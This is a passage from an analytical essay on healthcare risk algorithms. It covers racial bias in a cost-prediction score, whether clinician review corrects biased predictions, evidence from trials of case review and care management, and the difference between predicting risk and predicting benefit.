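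A programme should record the two separately and ask those who decline why. Some will have a settled preference, which the programme should respect. Others may decline because the call came in the wrong language or during a shift. If one group declines more often, that is a reason to change the offer before concluding that its members don't want help.

Reviewers should also record why they strike or add each name, because a count of rejections doesn't show whether patients were rejected as "recovered" or as "difficult". Acceptance rates need caution too, because they rest on small numbers. The average practice in the Partners study reviewed 76 patients. If it accepts two thirds of them, the standard error of that share is about 5 percentage points, and for a group of 20 patients within the practice it is more than 10. A health system would have to pool several practices or several years before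 accusing any one reviewer of bias.

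## Whether human review corrects a flawed score

In October 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues published their findings on racial bias in Impact Pro, an algorithm sold by the UnitedHealth Group subsidiary Optum. Optum replied that the score was never meant to decide anything alone. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes the company as calling its cost model "just one of many data elements" used to select patients, the most important being the doctor's expertise. Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database. In another report archived there, the company said it advised customers never to treat such tools as "a substitute for a doctor's expertise".

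In Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, the company correctly says that the model predicted cost well, "which is what it was designed to do". The rest of its reply depends on the assumption that doctors who review the score will notice what a cost prediction misses and make up for it.

On October 25, 2019, Linda Lacewell, head of New York's Department of Financial Services, and Howard Zucker, the state's health commissioner, wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, and they said the results were unlawful in New York whether or not anyone had intended them. The Becker's Hospital Review article *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* described the letter as the first step in an investigation. Neither the state nor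 the company appears to have published an outcome.

Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, made a fairer case for the company than it made for itself. She asked Fierce Healthcare whether the fault lay in the tool or in how people used it, since good practice combines several kinds of information and the study covered only one medical centre. If the fault lay in how people used it, a hospital with careful reviewers could run a fair programme on a biased score. The data from that medical centre allow a rough test of this possibility.

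### What review changed at one hospital

The hospital's doctors received background from medical records and claims for each patient above the 55th percentile of predicted cost. Enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the sample, or about 1,300 of 100,000 patient-years (each is one patient observed for one calendar year). Even if all of them had come from the top 3%, who qualified automatically, more than half of that group would not have enrolled. People therefore had plenty of room to change who enrolled after the score was calculated.

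Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled with four simulated groups of the same size.

| How the 1.3% are chosen | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random within each score band | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Sickest predicted patients within each score band | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
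| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Sickest predicted patients, whatever their score | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

A score band here is one percentile of the original score. The second row shows what would have happened if the hospital had enrolled the same number of people from each band but drawn their names from a hat. That group would have been 18.3% Black. The actual figure of 19.2% is higher by about 12 patient-years out of 1,300. The P-value for the difference is 0.83, which means that if enrolment really had been a lottery within each band, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 83% of the time. (The paper also gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points for each share. That looks too small for 1,300 records, where one would expect about 1 point, and it doesn't fit the P-value.)

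Picking the sickest people within the same bands would have raised the Black share to 26.9%. Actual enrolment moved the share about a tenth of the way from the lottery result to that figure. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors "redress a small part of the algorithm's bias", but this seems to overstate the evidence, because the data are just as compatible with no correction.

The last column is more damaging to the company's argument. Enrolled patients had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, no more than under the lottery, even though doctors are supposed to recognise illness that past spending hides. Choosing the sickest patients within each band would have captured almost twice that share. Enrolment wasn't random, though, because enrolled patients accounted for only 2.9% of costs, compared with 4.4% under the lottery. One possible reason is that nursing-home residents, whose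 care tends to be expensive, were not eligible. The programme may also have reduced its members' costs.

The comparison could miss good work by doctors. It covers everything between the score and enrolment, including eligibility rules and whether the patient agreed. If doctors referred more Black patients but care managers reached fewer of them, the two effects would cancel out. The lottery also takes the number of people enrolled from each band as given. If a doctor went far down the list to refer Joan, the shift worker whose low spending hid her heart failure, her enrolment would add to the number the lottery draws from her band. The simulation would therefore not measure the benefit of looking that far down the list.

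The simulations measure enrolment against predicted illness, whereas the hospital had asked its doctors who would benefit. A doctor who passed over a very ill patient because the programme couldn't help her would appear in this table to have missed her. So the test can't show that the doctors did nothing useful. But the company's reply holds only if they corrected a large bias, and the results contain no sign of that.

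### Clinicians shown a biased prediction

One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers can measure this tendency by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians correct a flawed model's predictions in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. As The Hospitalist reports, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each case, they judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases unaided, then six with an AI model's predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers had deliberately biased the models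 behind three of the six predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

Without a model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a biased one lowered it by 11.3 points, mostly because clinicians diagnosed diseases that patients didn't have. Based on these figures, clinicians would be less accurate on average with a model than without one if more than about one in five of its predictions were biased.

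Half of the participants also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray the model relied on. The researchers made the biased models' faults obvious. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that relied on low bone density in patients over 80, which has nothing to do with the diagnosis. Jabbour expected clinicians to notice such faults and discount the advice, but they hardly did. Biased models with explanations still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, which Healthcare Dive notes was not a statistically significant improvement over biased models without them.

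The wording of the advice may matter more than its explanation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, choosing the police only if they thought he might turn violent. For each summary, the researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion between participants.

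Without AI advice, clinicians were no more likely to send the police to Black or Muslim men. The researchers then gave some of them recommendations from a language model trained to favour calling the police for those men. When the advice was phrased as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), the odds that a clinician would call the police were 1.54 times as high for a Black man as for a white man, and 1.49 times as high for a Muslim man as for a man whose religion the summary didn't mention. When the same model only flagged a call for risk of violence, neither difference was statistically significant.

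The figures for race alone don't establish that flags are safer than instructions, because their uncertainty ranges overlap substantially (1.06 to 2.25 for instructions, 0.76 to 1.65 for flags). The evidence on whether clinicians followed the model is much stronger. An instruction from the biased model to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would do so, while a flag from it had no detectable effect. Clinicians did respond to flags from an unbiased model, although less strongly than to its instructions. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model raised the alarm so often that clinicians stopped believing it. They also concede that stating a man's race explicitly may have put participants on their guard, so the lack of bias at the start may not hold in real emergencies.

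Adam and colleagues consider a risk score closer to a flag than to an instruction. That is true of a score on its own, but a rule that everyone above the 97th percentile qualifies turns the score into an instruction. A health system could instead show reviewers the score as one fact among several and leave the "enrol" box blank.

Experience offers only limited protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win their trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The review warns against applying these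 figures directly to ordinary practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

Another 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a simulated diagnostic study in which wrong advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without help. The review also reports that people defer to a computer more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most of this research uses written cases. It tested an assistant that made suggestions while the doctor was talking to the patient, and it also found a sign of over-reliance.

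A biased risk score is probably harder to catch when a doctor is choosing patients for a nurse's help than when he is making a diagnosis. A radiologist who doubts the computer can look at the image again, but a doctor who doubts Joan's score of 1.5 has nothing to compare it with, because it correctly forecasts her spending. He could check every prediction on his list for a year without finding the fault. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* makes a related distinction between occasional errors in AI advice and systematic ones, which people may go on to repeat in their own decisions.

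But doctors who review lists for care management don't always follow them. At Partners HealthCare, they left out about a third of the patients the algorithm had listed, and some practices left out far more. So deference can't be the whole explanation for why review fails to correct a score's bias. Reviewers can disagree with a score often and still not correct its bias if their disagreements are unrelated to whose needs it understates.

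### Required case review at Veterans Affairs hospitals

The best evidence that review can help comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for American veterans. Its Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) estimates the chance that a patient prescribed opioids will have an overdose or a suicide-related event in the next year. Unlike a cost prediction, the score predicts the harm that doctors want to prevent. According to *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*, the software updates the score daily from medical records and displays it next to recommended precautions and other treatments for pain.

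In March 2018 the agency ordered its medical centres to review every patient in the top 1% of risk. A team with expertise in several fields had to examine the patient's prescriptions and risks and decide whether to change the treatment. The agency later extended the order to the top 5%, and it chose at random which of its 140 centres would do so in February 2019 and which in August. Researchers could then compare patients between the top 1% and the top 5% at centres that had to review them with similar patients at centres that did not yet have to. The trial covered 44,042 patients, each for up to 127 days.

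| | Review not yet required | Review required |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 32,197 | 11,845 |
| Had a case review | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| Had a serious adverse event, such as an overdose or a fall | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Died | 6.7% | 6.9% |

The raw death rates were almost the same. After the researchers adjusted for the date, the medical centre and the patients' characteristics, the odds of death were 22% lower where review was required (95% confidence interval, 6% to 35% lower). This design requires the adjustment for date because the required reviews all came later than most of the comparison period. But the researchers added deaths as an outcome after the trial had begun and treated the result as exploratory. They found no significant change in serious adverse events, their main outcome. Reviews may have uncovered more of these events, which would hide a real improvement.

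The effect on deaths also looks too large for the reviews alone to explain. The 22% lower odds of death mean about 1.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients, and the order led to about 26 more reviews per 100 patients. If the reviews alone explained the drop, every 100 extra reviews would have prevented about 5.5 deaths within four months, in a group where only 6.7 in 100 would otherwise have died. It's hard to believe that a team meeting prevents four deaths in five. The "very high risk" label on the screen may have changed how doctors treated patients who never had a formal review, or chance may have exaggerated the benefit.

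Reviews may even have harmed some patients. Auty, Barr and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients*, studied 28,251 veterans who were newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder during the trial. The odds of dying within 90 days were 1.74 times as high for patients whose medical centres had the wider review order. Among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but none afterwards, the odds were 5.87 times as high. Stopping opioids suddenly can be dangerous, so the order may have led doctors to end prescriptions abruptly for patients who needed a more gradual change.

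This second result is no more certain than the first. The confidence interval for 1.74 runs from 1.06 to 2.87, and the one for 5.87 from 1.85 to 18.58. Auty and colleagues decided after the fact to compare patients by prescription, and doctors did not stop prescriptions at random. Both findings can be true because they concern different groups of patients. A health system that requires review should therefore track what reviewers do to patients as well as how many cases they complete.

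The agency also tested whether a warning would lead centres to complete more reviews. It randomly chose half of the centres to receive a version of the order that warned of extra support and oversight if they completed too few. Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool*, found no effect on deaths or serious opioid-related events. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, patients were more likely to have a review at the centres that did not receive the warning.

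The trial has a further limitation as support for the company's argument. The teams accepted the scores and considered how to help the people selected, but they didn't look for patients whose scores were too low. The trial therefore offers some evidence that clinicians can use a sound score to help patients, but it doesn't test whether they can correct a biased one.

### A required signature that keeps people out

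A human decision can also make an automated system less fair. A current example is Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A 2025 law requires many adults to work, study or volunteer, typically for 80 hours a month, to keep their coverage. When Arkansas tried an earlier version of this rule, 18,164 people lost coverage. States must apply the new rule by January 1, 2027, and must exempt people who are "medically frail". They identify these people mainly from claims data, and some states also require a doctor to certify that the person qualifies.

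Basu and Berkowitz (2026), in *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms*, simulated these decisions for 17 states, using survey answers from 75,043 adults with Medicaid. In their model, a disabled person has to pass up to three hurdles. Her condition must be on the state's list and severe enough, the claims must show it, and in some states a doctor must certify it. With certificates, the chance that the state exempts someone who meets the medical criteria is roughly:

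*chance of exemption = chance that claims show the condition × chance of obtaining a certificate*

Basu and Berkowitz assume that claims show the condition for 72% of eligible white people and 58% of eligible Black people, before adjustments for where people live and how well a state shares data. They also assume that 81% of white people and 64% of Black people who need a certificate obtain one. Multiplying these rates gives 58% for white people and 37% for Black people. Requiring a doctor's signature lowers both groups' chances and widens the gap between them from 14 percentage points to 21.

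Under existing rules, the simulated states identified an average of 31.4% of disabled adults as medically frail. The average was 22.5% in the seven states that require a certificate and 37.5% in the ten that don't, though the two groups also differ in other ways. A redesigned system without certificates identified 45.6%.

Ending certificates explains only some of that increase, because Basu and Berkowitz also lengthened the list of qualifying conditions, lowered the required level of disability and assumed better data sharing. They attribute most of the gain to the longer list and the lower threshold. But those two changes enlarged the eligible group by only about an eighth (from 49.8% to 55.8%), while the share identified rose by almost half. So better data and the end of certificates together seem to account for more of the gain than the paper suggests.

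These results come from a simulation. Basu and Berkowitz took the probabilities from published research on how different groups use care, and did not observe anyone applying for a certificate. They counted as disabled anyone who reported difficulty with at least one of six things, such as hearing or walking, which is broader than most states' definition of frailty. Basu is also affiliated with Waymark, a company in San Francisco. The 45.6% is best read as an illustration of what the assumptions imply. Even in the simulation, the redesign missed more than half of disabled adults and narrowed the gap between Black and white people only from 12.8 to 11.5 percentage points.

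Whatever the exact numbers, the doctor can turn down a person identified from the claims data but can't add one whom the data missed. The patient also has to find the doctor, get an appointment and bring back the form. People who have trouble getting care are the most likely both to be missing from the claims data and to fail to complete these steps.

### What a reviewer needs to correct a score

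When a programme has a fixed number of places, the value of review comes down to a subtraction:

*gain from review = people in need whom the reviewer adds − people in need whom the reviewer removes*

Suppose a reviewer removes 100 names from the score's list and adds 100 others. If 40 of the people she removed need the programme and 70 of those she added do, 30 more people in need get a place. A reviewer who approves every name doesn't improve the list, and neither does one who swaps people at random, however often she disagrees with the score. At the hospital in the 2019 study, the people chosen after review had about as much recorded illness as people chosen by lottery would have had.

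To do better than that, the reviewer needs information that the score lacks. The hospital gave its doctors background from claims and medical records, but the score had already used the claims, so doctors could only learn from them why it was high or low. A recent conversation with the patient, or a note about missed appointments, would give the doctor a reason to disagree. The experiments on biased advice also suggest asking for the doctor's own opinion before showing the score. This is an inference from research on diagnosis and would have to be tested in care management, where starting with the algorithm ensures that no patient is overlooked.

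Reviewers have little time to gather such information. In a practice with 1,500 patients spread evenly over the scores, 630 would fall between the 55th and 97th percentiles, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 52 hours. The Veterans Health Administration had a direct order, a purpose-built screen and a much shorter list, but its centres still reviewed only 29.8% of the patients in the wider group. The expansion strained clinicians' time at many centres. A health system that can't spare the hours would do better to review a few dozen carefully chosen patients than to have a doctor glance at several hundred.

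The reviewer also needs the authority to overrule the score in both directions. Reviewers are commonly allowed to remove names from the list, but to help Joan they would need to be able to add them. Formal authority may mean little if an employer discourages its use. *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC* (Blumenthal, 2025) raised the concern that people reviewing treatment requests at UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, may have felt pressure to follow machine-generated recommendations. The letter, written by the senior Democrat on the Senate's investigations subcommittee, states a suspicion rather than a finding. It concerns treatment approval rather than care management, but a nurse whose manager counts her departures from the list as errors is in much the same position.

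Outsiders usually can't tell whether such pressure exists. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026), a policy memo about Medicaid, says that patients, clinicians and regulators often cannot see whether "meaningful human oversight occurred". It proposes audits led by nurses and says that automated systems routinely override nurses' judgment. A simpler first step would be for every programme to publish how often reviewers add and remove names. A rate close to zero for either would be a warning, although a high rate wouldn't prove that the changes were good.

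A reviewer can't help people whose names she never sees, however good her judgment. The hospital's threshold, the 55th percentile, was unusually low, but reviewers still didn't see anyone below it. A programme could add a small random sample of these people to each reviewer's list, along with anyone whose record suggests that care has broken down, such as a person with diabetes who has stopped collecting her insulin.

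Finally, reviewers need to learn how their decisions turned out. A doctor who removes a patient from the list may never hear that the patient was later admitted to hospital. Twice a year, a programme could show reviewers what happened to the people they added, the people they removed and a sample of those who were never on the list. The outcomes should include symptoms and daily functioning, because reviewers who saw only costs would learn to repeat the score's mistake. A programme could also include a few test cases with misleading scores, as the experimenters did, to find out how often its reviewers notice.

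None of the studies described here tested a review with all of these features, so nobody knows how much bias a well-designed one would remove. Such a review would certainly take a lot of doctors' time. Retraining the score to predict chronic conditions would take none, and in a simulation, enrolling the people with the highest retrained scores raised the Black share of enrollees at the hospital to 29.2%. A health system that knows its score has the wrong label should change the label first, and have reviewers spend their time on facts that no label would capture.

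## High risk and likely benefit are different things

Even a score trained on illness instead of cost only forecasts what will happen to a patient. A health system that gives care management to the people with the highest scores also assumes that they will gain most from the programme. *Charlson comorbidity health analytics* (Charlson, Wells and Hollenberg, 2026), for example, presents a score built from 38 chronic conditions as a way to find the highest-risk patients so that programmes to prevent hospital stays can focus on them. *New healthcare payment models* (2025) uses expected hospital stays as a basis for allocating care coordination. Whether the assumption holds may depend on the programme, and a risk score contains no information about the programme.

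### Risk, benefit and a choice between two groups

Risk is the chance that an outcome, such as a hospital admission, will happen to a patient under usual care. Benefit is the amount by which the programme would lower that chance:

*benefit = risk under usual care − risk with the programme*

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a formula that predicts an outcome (a "prognostic rule") from one that predicts whether an intervention will succeed (a "prescriptive rule"). Medicare's HCC score and the commercial scores built on claims data are prognostic.

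Suppose a programme has 100 places and must choose between two groups of 100 people. The figures are invented.

| | Higher-risk group | Lower-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of admission under usual care | 40% | 20% |
| Risk of admission with the programme | 38% | 12% |
| Admissions expected without the programme | 40 | 20 |
| Admissions expected with the programme | 38 | 12 |
| Admissions avoided | 2 | 8 |

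A programme that ranks people by risk gives all its places to the higher-risk group and avoids 2 admissions, when it could have avoided 8 by giving the places to the lower-risk group. This can happen even if the score is accurate. The higher-risk people may already have specialists who coordinate their care, while many of the others may be taking a new blood thinner incorrectly, which a nurse can correct in one visit.

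Ranking by risk can still be right when the programme reduces everyone's risk by a similar proportion, because benefit equals risk multiplied by the proportion removed. If the programme cut everyone's risk by a tenth, it would avoid 4 admissions in the higher-risk group and 2 in the other. In the table, it removes 5% of the higher-risk group's risk and 40% of the other group's. Since the higher-risk people start with twice the risk, they gain more as long as the proportional reduction in their risk is more than half that of the others. Risk also limits the benefit, because someone with a 3% chance of admission can't gain more than 3 percentage points.

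### Why expensive patients become cheaper without help

Programmes for high-cost patients often report large savings by comparing each patient's costs before and after enrolment. Most of the apparent saving can be regression to the mean, because patients chosen when their costs are unusually high tend to have costs closer to average later, even without the programme.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 are frail and have a 60% chance of a hospital stay every year, and the other 900 have a 10% chance. This year, about 60 of the frail group and 90 of the others go into hospital, so most of those admitted are lower-risk people having a bad year. A programme enrols all 150 and does nothing for them. Next year, about 36 of the 60 and 9 of the 90 go into hospital, 45 in all. The share with a hospital stay has dropped from 100% to 30%, though nobody's underlying risk has changed.

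The 150 are still twice as likely as the average member to go into hospital, so past admissions do predict future ones. A well-calibrated risk score would put their average risk at 30%, which is a far better baseline than what happened to them the year before.

*Digital health tools and point solutions* (2026) describes how this error inflates the savings that vendors report to employers and insurers. A vendor enrols people who had a heart attack last year and compares their costs after enrolment with their costs that year. But many of them have since had a stent or bypass operation and won't need another, so their costs would have dropped anyway.

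Before-and-after comparisons remain common. *Impact of an Interdisciplinary Care Program on Health Outcomes in Older Patients* (2025) reports that the rate of conventional hospital stays among older people with several illnesses was 46% lower after they joined a programme than in the year before. Its count of events covers the 103 of 200 patients who had completed a year of follow-up, which probably leaves out those who died early. The programme may have helped them, but this kind of comparison can't show how much of the fall would have happened without it.

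### Trials of programmes for high-risk patients

The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers, in one of the poorest cities in the United States, made "hotspotting" famous. Its staff used daily hospital data to find people who were repeatedly admitted, then sent nurses, social workers and community health workers to help them after they went home. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) tested the programme by randomly assigning 800 patients to it or to usual care between 2014 and 2017.

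Staff chose patients who had been in hospital at least once in the six months before the current stay, had two or more chronic conditions, and had at least two further difficulties, such as homelessness, drug use or lack of social support. They did not use a predictive score. Patients in the programme received an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of them had been readmitted, compared with 61.7% of the control group.

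If the Coalition had looked only at its own patients, it would have seen the chance of a hospital admission fall by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrolment and the six months after. The entry rule explains this fall, because it required everyone to have been in hospital in the earlier period, so the share admitted started at about 100% and could only fall. It fell by just as much in the control group. When Finkelstein and colleagues instead compared the programme's patients with themselves 12 to 18 months before enrolment, admissions appeared to rise by 29 points.

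The trial rules out a reduction of more than about 6 percentage points, but a smaller one could still have been worthwhile. The Camden Coalition notes that its patients were more complex than those in other trials and that the sample was too small to study subgroups. Help also came later than planned. Only 28% of patients had both a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven, partly because some patients lacked a telephone or stable housing and doctors had few available appointments.

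The PRISMATIC trial in Wales, reported in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018), tested a risk score directly. It followed 230,099 patients of 32 general practices. The practices received software called PRISM, which used 37 facts about each patient to predict the chance of an emergency admission in the next year. Every practice began without the software, and the researchers randomly chose the order in which groups of practices received it (a "stepped-wedge" design). Practices also received payments to identify and manage high-risk patients, but they didn't have to do that work until they had the software.

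Emergency admissions rose by about 1% once practices had the software, days in hospital by 3%, and costs by £76 per patient per year. Snooks and colleagues suggest that the scores alerted doctors to unmet needs and made them readier to send patients to hospital. That may be partly right, but the pattern of costs doesn't fit it well. By the trial's figures, about three fifths of the extra cost came from the 80% of patients with the lowest scores, whom the software gave doctors no reason to treat differently. Among the 0.5% with the highest scores, admissions rose if one analyses their logarithm and fell slightly if one analyses the plain number. The trial gives good evidence that the software did not reduce admissions, and weaker evidence that it raised them. (A survey also found better physical health after practices got the software, but its scores rate the highest-risk patients as physically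 healthier than the lowest-risk ones, which casts doubt on the result.)

The Veterans Health Administration has tested intensive primary care for high-risk patients more than once. At one site, Zulman, Pal Chee and colleagues identified 583 patients in the top 5% for cost or predicted risk of a hospital stay and randomly chose 150 of them for an intensive programme. The programme did not change their use of care or their costs, according to MDedge's *Intensive Outpatient Care for High-Need Patients Did Not Impact Utilization or Costs*.

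In a larger trial at five sites, Chang, Yoon and colleagues (2021, *Outcomes of a randomized quality improvement trial for high-risk Veterans*) analysed 3,783 patients who had recently been in hospital or an emergency department and were in the top 10% for predicted risk of a hospital stay within 90 days. The programme's teams of doctors, nurses, social workers and psychologists offered home visits, coaching and help with medicines. In its first year, the programme had covered its costs but produced no net savings, and some hoped that benefits would appear later. In the second year, patients assigned to the programme averaged 0.57 hospital stays, compared with 0.54 for the others. Both groups had started at 0.76, so a before-and-after comparison would have made the programme appear to reduce hospital stays by 25%.

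Costs in the programme group rose by $1,479 per patient relative to the control group, but the standard error was nearly $4,000, so the trial can't exclude a useful saving. The comparison group also had unusually good care, since the agency's ordinary clinics already gave patients a nurse care manager and access to a social worker. And 41% of those assigned to the programme never had a visit with its team, because they declined or because the team judged from their records that they wouldn't benefit. If the programme had prevented 10 admissions per 100 patients it saw, that would have been only about 6 per 100 assigned to it. Chang and colleagues did find more primary care and mental health visits, and patients reported somewhat more trust in their care.

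Other programmes have done better. Finkelstein and colleagues cite trials in which help after a hospital stay cut readmissions among Medicare patients by 15% to 45%, though those patients had simpler needs. Sheth and colleagues cite randomized evaluations in California, Tennessee and Philadelphia that found large reductions in emergency visits and hospital stays. In the *Hotspotters Project*, a Dutch trial whose protocol appeared in August 2025, patients will wait two to eight months for help so that the researchers can observe how much their use of care falls on its own.

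### Did the score fail, or the programme?

PRISMATIC suggests that when a programme for high-risk patients shows no effect, a better score would often not help. Given one patient who had an emergency admission and one who didn't, the Welsh score ranked them correctly about 75% of the time, as well as comparable tools did. Although it underestimated the highest risks, it broadly identified the right people, but the practices lacked services to offer them. The planned improvement in access to community teams with several kinds of staff never happened. Practice staff had two hours of training, logged in to the tool about eight times per practice, and mostly printed lists to meet the conditions for payment.

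In Camden, by contrast, most patients did receive the service. Selecting patients by past admissions also identified people likely to return to hospital, since 62% of the control group did so within six months. The programme either couldn't prevent such admissions or came too late to do so. A more accurate forecast would have helped its nurses find more of the people likely to return, but it wouldn't have helped them prevent those admissions.

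Finding a fault in the score takes a different test from finding one in the programme. An analyst can check the score by comparing its forecasts with what happens to people under usual care. Testing the programme requires researchers to randomly assign people already on the list to receive it or not. Neither test shows whether another list would have been better. To find that out, a health system would have to randomly assign clinics to different lists while keeping the programme the same. None of the trials above did this.

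An American insurer's heart-failure programme comes closer to comparing lists, though without randomization. *On the Impact of Predictive Analytics–Driven Disease Management Interventions* (2022) studied Medicare Advantage members between 2013 and 2018. An algorithm used about 500 facts per person to predict who would be hospitalized within six months, and nurses phoned those at highest risk to review their medicines, arrange appointments and explain their condition. The researchers matched 1,592 of these members with 1,592 others who received the same calls through the insurer's usual channels. The two groups had similar ages and current DxCG scores, but the algorithm gave them average risks of 77% and 39% respectively.

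In the year after the calls, outpatient spending was $1,517 lower in the higher-risk group. Total medical spending was $965 lower, but the uncertainty range was $3,277 lower to $1,347 higher, so there may have been no saving overall. The study's stronger evidence is that, among members whom nurses did not call, those with high predicted risk cost about $1,981 more than those with low predicted risk. If the calls removed that difference, they helped the higher-risk members more, as selection by risk assumes.

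This is plausible for a single disease in which nurses know what to look for. But in the higher-risk groups, members the nurses didn't call cost about $18,000, compared with about $27,000 for those they called. The two sets of members must have differed in ways the matching missed, so the members who weren't called are a poor guide to what would have happened without the calls. One of the researchers also worked for an insurer, Independence Blue Cross.

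### How North Carolina predicted benefit

Impactability is how much a given programme would improve a given patient's outcome. It is harder to predict than risk because nobody ever observes it. An analyst can see the patient's outcome either with the programme or without it, but not both, and has to estimate the missing outcome from similar patients.

*Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy* (DuBard and Jackson, 2018) describes how Community Care of North Carolina did this. The organisation supported more than 1.6 million people on Medicaid but could give intensive help to fewer than 1% of them at a time. Its analysts used two regressions, each fitted to a different group of people.

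They began with 14,839 patients from 2010 whom no care manager had approached. From these patients' records, the first regression learned to predict spending over the following six months in the absence of help. The analysts then applied it to 23,455 patients who had spoken with a care manager at least once in 2011 or 2012, which gave each of them an expected level of spending without the programme. The difference from what they really spent was the estimated saving:

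*estimated saving = expected spending without help − actual spending with help*

A man whose expected spending was $2,000 a month and whose actual spending was $1,500 has an estimated saving of $500. Some of that may be luck, so his figure alone isn't very reliable. The second regression used data from all 23,455 people to predict the estimated saving from facts known before the care manager's first contact. Its output for a new patient is the impactability score, in dollars per month over six months. The organisation gave priority to people with scores above 200, who made up about 0.7% of members in 2017.

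The inputs were age, sex, race, disability, diagnoses, visits, costs and prescriptions, all taken from administrative records, mainly claims data. Two kinds of information predicted savings better than any diagnosis or total cost did: whether patients collected their long-term medicines on time, and spending that their illnesses didn't explain, especially on preventable hospital and emergency visits. The analysts measured this unexplained spending by subtracting the median preventable cost of people with similar illnesses from the patient's own. A severe illness alone rarely produced a high score. Of 337 people with diabetes who were on dialysis, only 38 scored 200 or more.

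DuBard and Jackson then went back to the patients from both periods and used each of five methods to select 5,000 of them. Within each group, they compared the patients who had received care management with those who had not.

| How the 5,000 were chosen | Fall in monthly spending with care management | Fall without it | Estimated saving per patient over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest impactability scores | $1,093 | $106 | $5,922 |
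| Most emergency visits | $563 | $105 | $2,748 |
| Most hospital stays | $742 | $379 | $2,178 |
| Highest HCC scores | $597 | $323 | $1,650 |
| Random sample | $262 | $17 | $1,470 |

Selecting people by impactability appears to save more than three times as much as selecting them by HCC score. Selecting those with the highest HCC scores saved only $180 more than choosing at random from people who had had at least one preventable hospital or emergency visit. The third column shows regression to the mean, as the monthly cost of people with many hospital stays fell by $379 without any care management.

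However, the comparison makes the impactability score look better than it is. DuBard and Jackson concede that they did not randomize, but argue that any bias should affect every method about equally. But one bias favors only their score, because they had fitted it to the savings of these same patients. Some patients ranked high because their costs happened to be low during those six months. The HCC score had no such advantage, so a fair test would have used new patients.

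Confounding, meaning differences between the groups other than the programme, is also a problem. The comparison patients came from an earlier period, so any change in North Carolina's prices or policies between 2010 and 2012 could look like an effect of care management. Someone who agrees to talk to a care manager may also be readier to change than someone with identical claims who hangs up. The researchers reduced this problem by counting a single conversation as treatment, but did not remove it. Both worked for the organisation whose programme they were assessing, and they did not subtract the cost of the care managers from the savings.

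### Moving a benefit score to another programme

Hospitals can often reuse a risk score from elsewhere after some recalibration, but an impactability score describes how patients responded to one particular service. Smith, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events*, studied what happened when a Wisconsin health system applied its score to a new programme. In the original programme, patients with high predicted benefit had 117 fewer unplanned hospital events per 100 people in a year than matched patients outside it, and Medicare paid about $11,500 less for each of them. Patients with low predicted benefit showed no clear gain. As in North Carolina, though, the score was built with data from many of these same patients.

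The new programme tested the score on different patients. Among high-risk patients with high predicted benefit, there were 65 fewer events per 100, with a confidence interval of 1 to 128, but no clear saving. Among moderate-risk patients with equally high predicted benefit, there were 72 more events per 100, a difference just short of statistical significance. The score had been developed mostly from data on high-risk patients, so it may not have applied to those at moderate risk. The service had also changed. Nurses in the new programme had about 75 patients each and contacted them once a month, whereas staff in the old one had 20 to 25 primary patients and contacted them three times a month.

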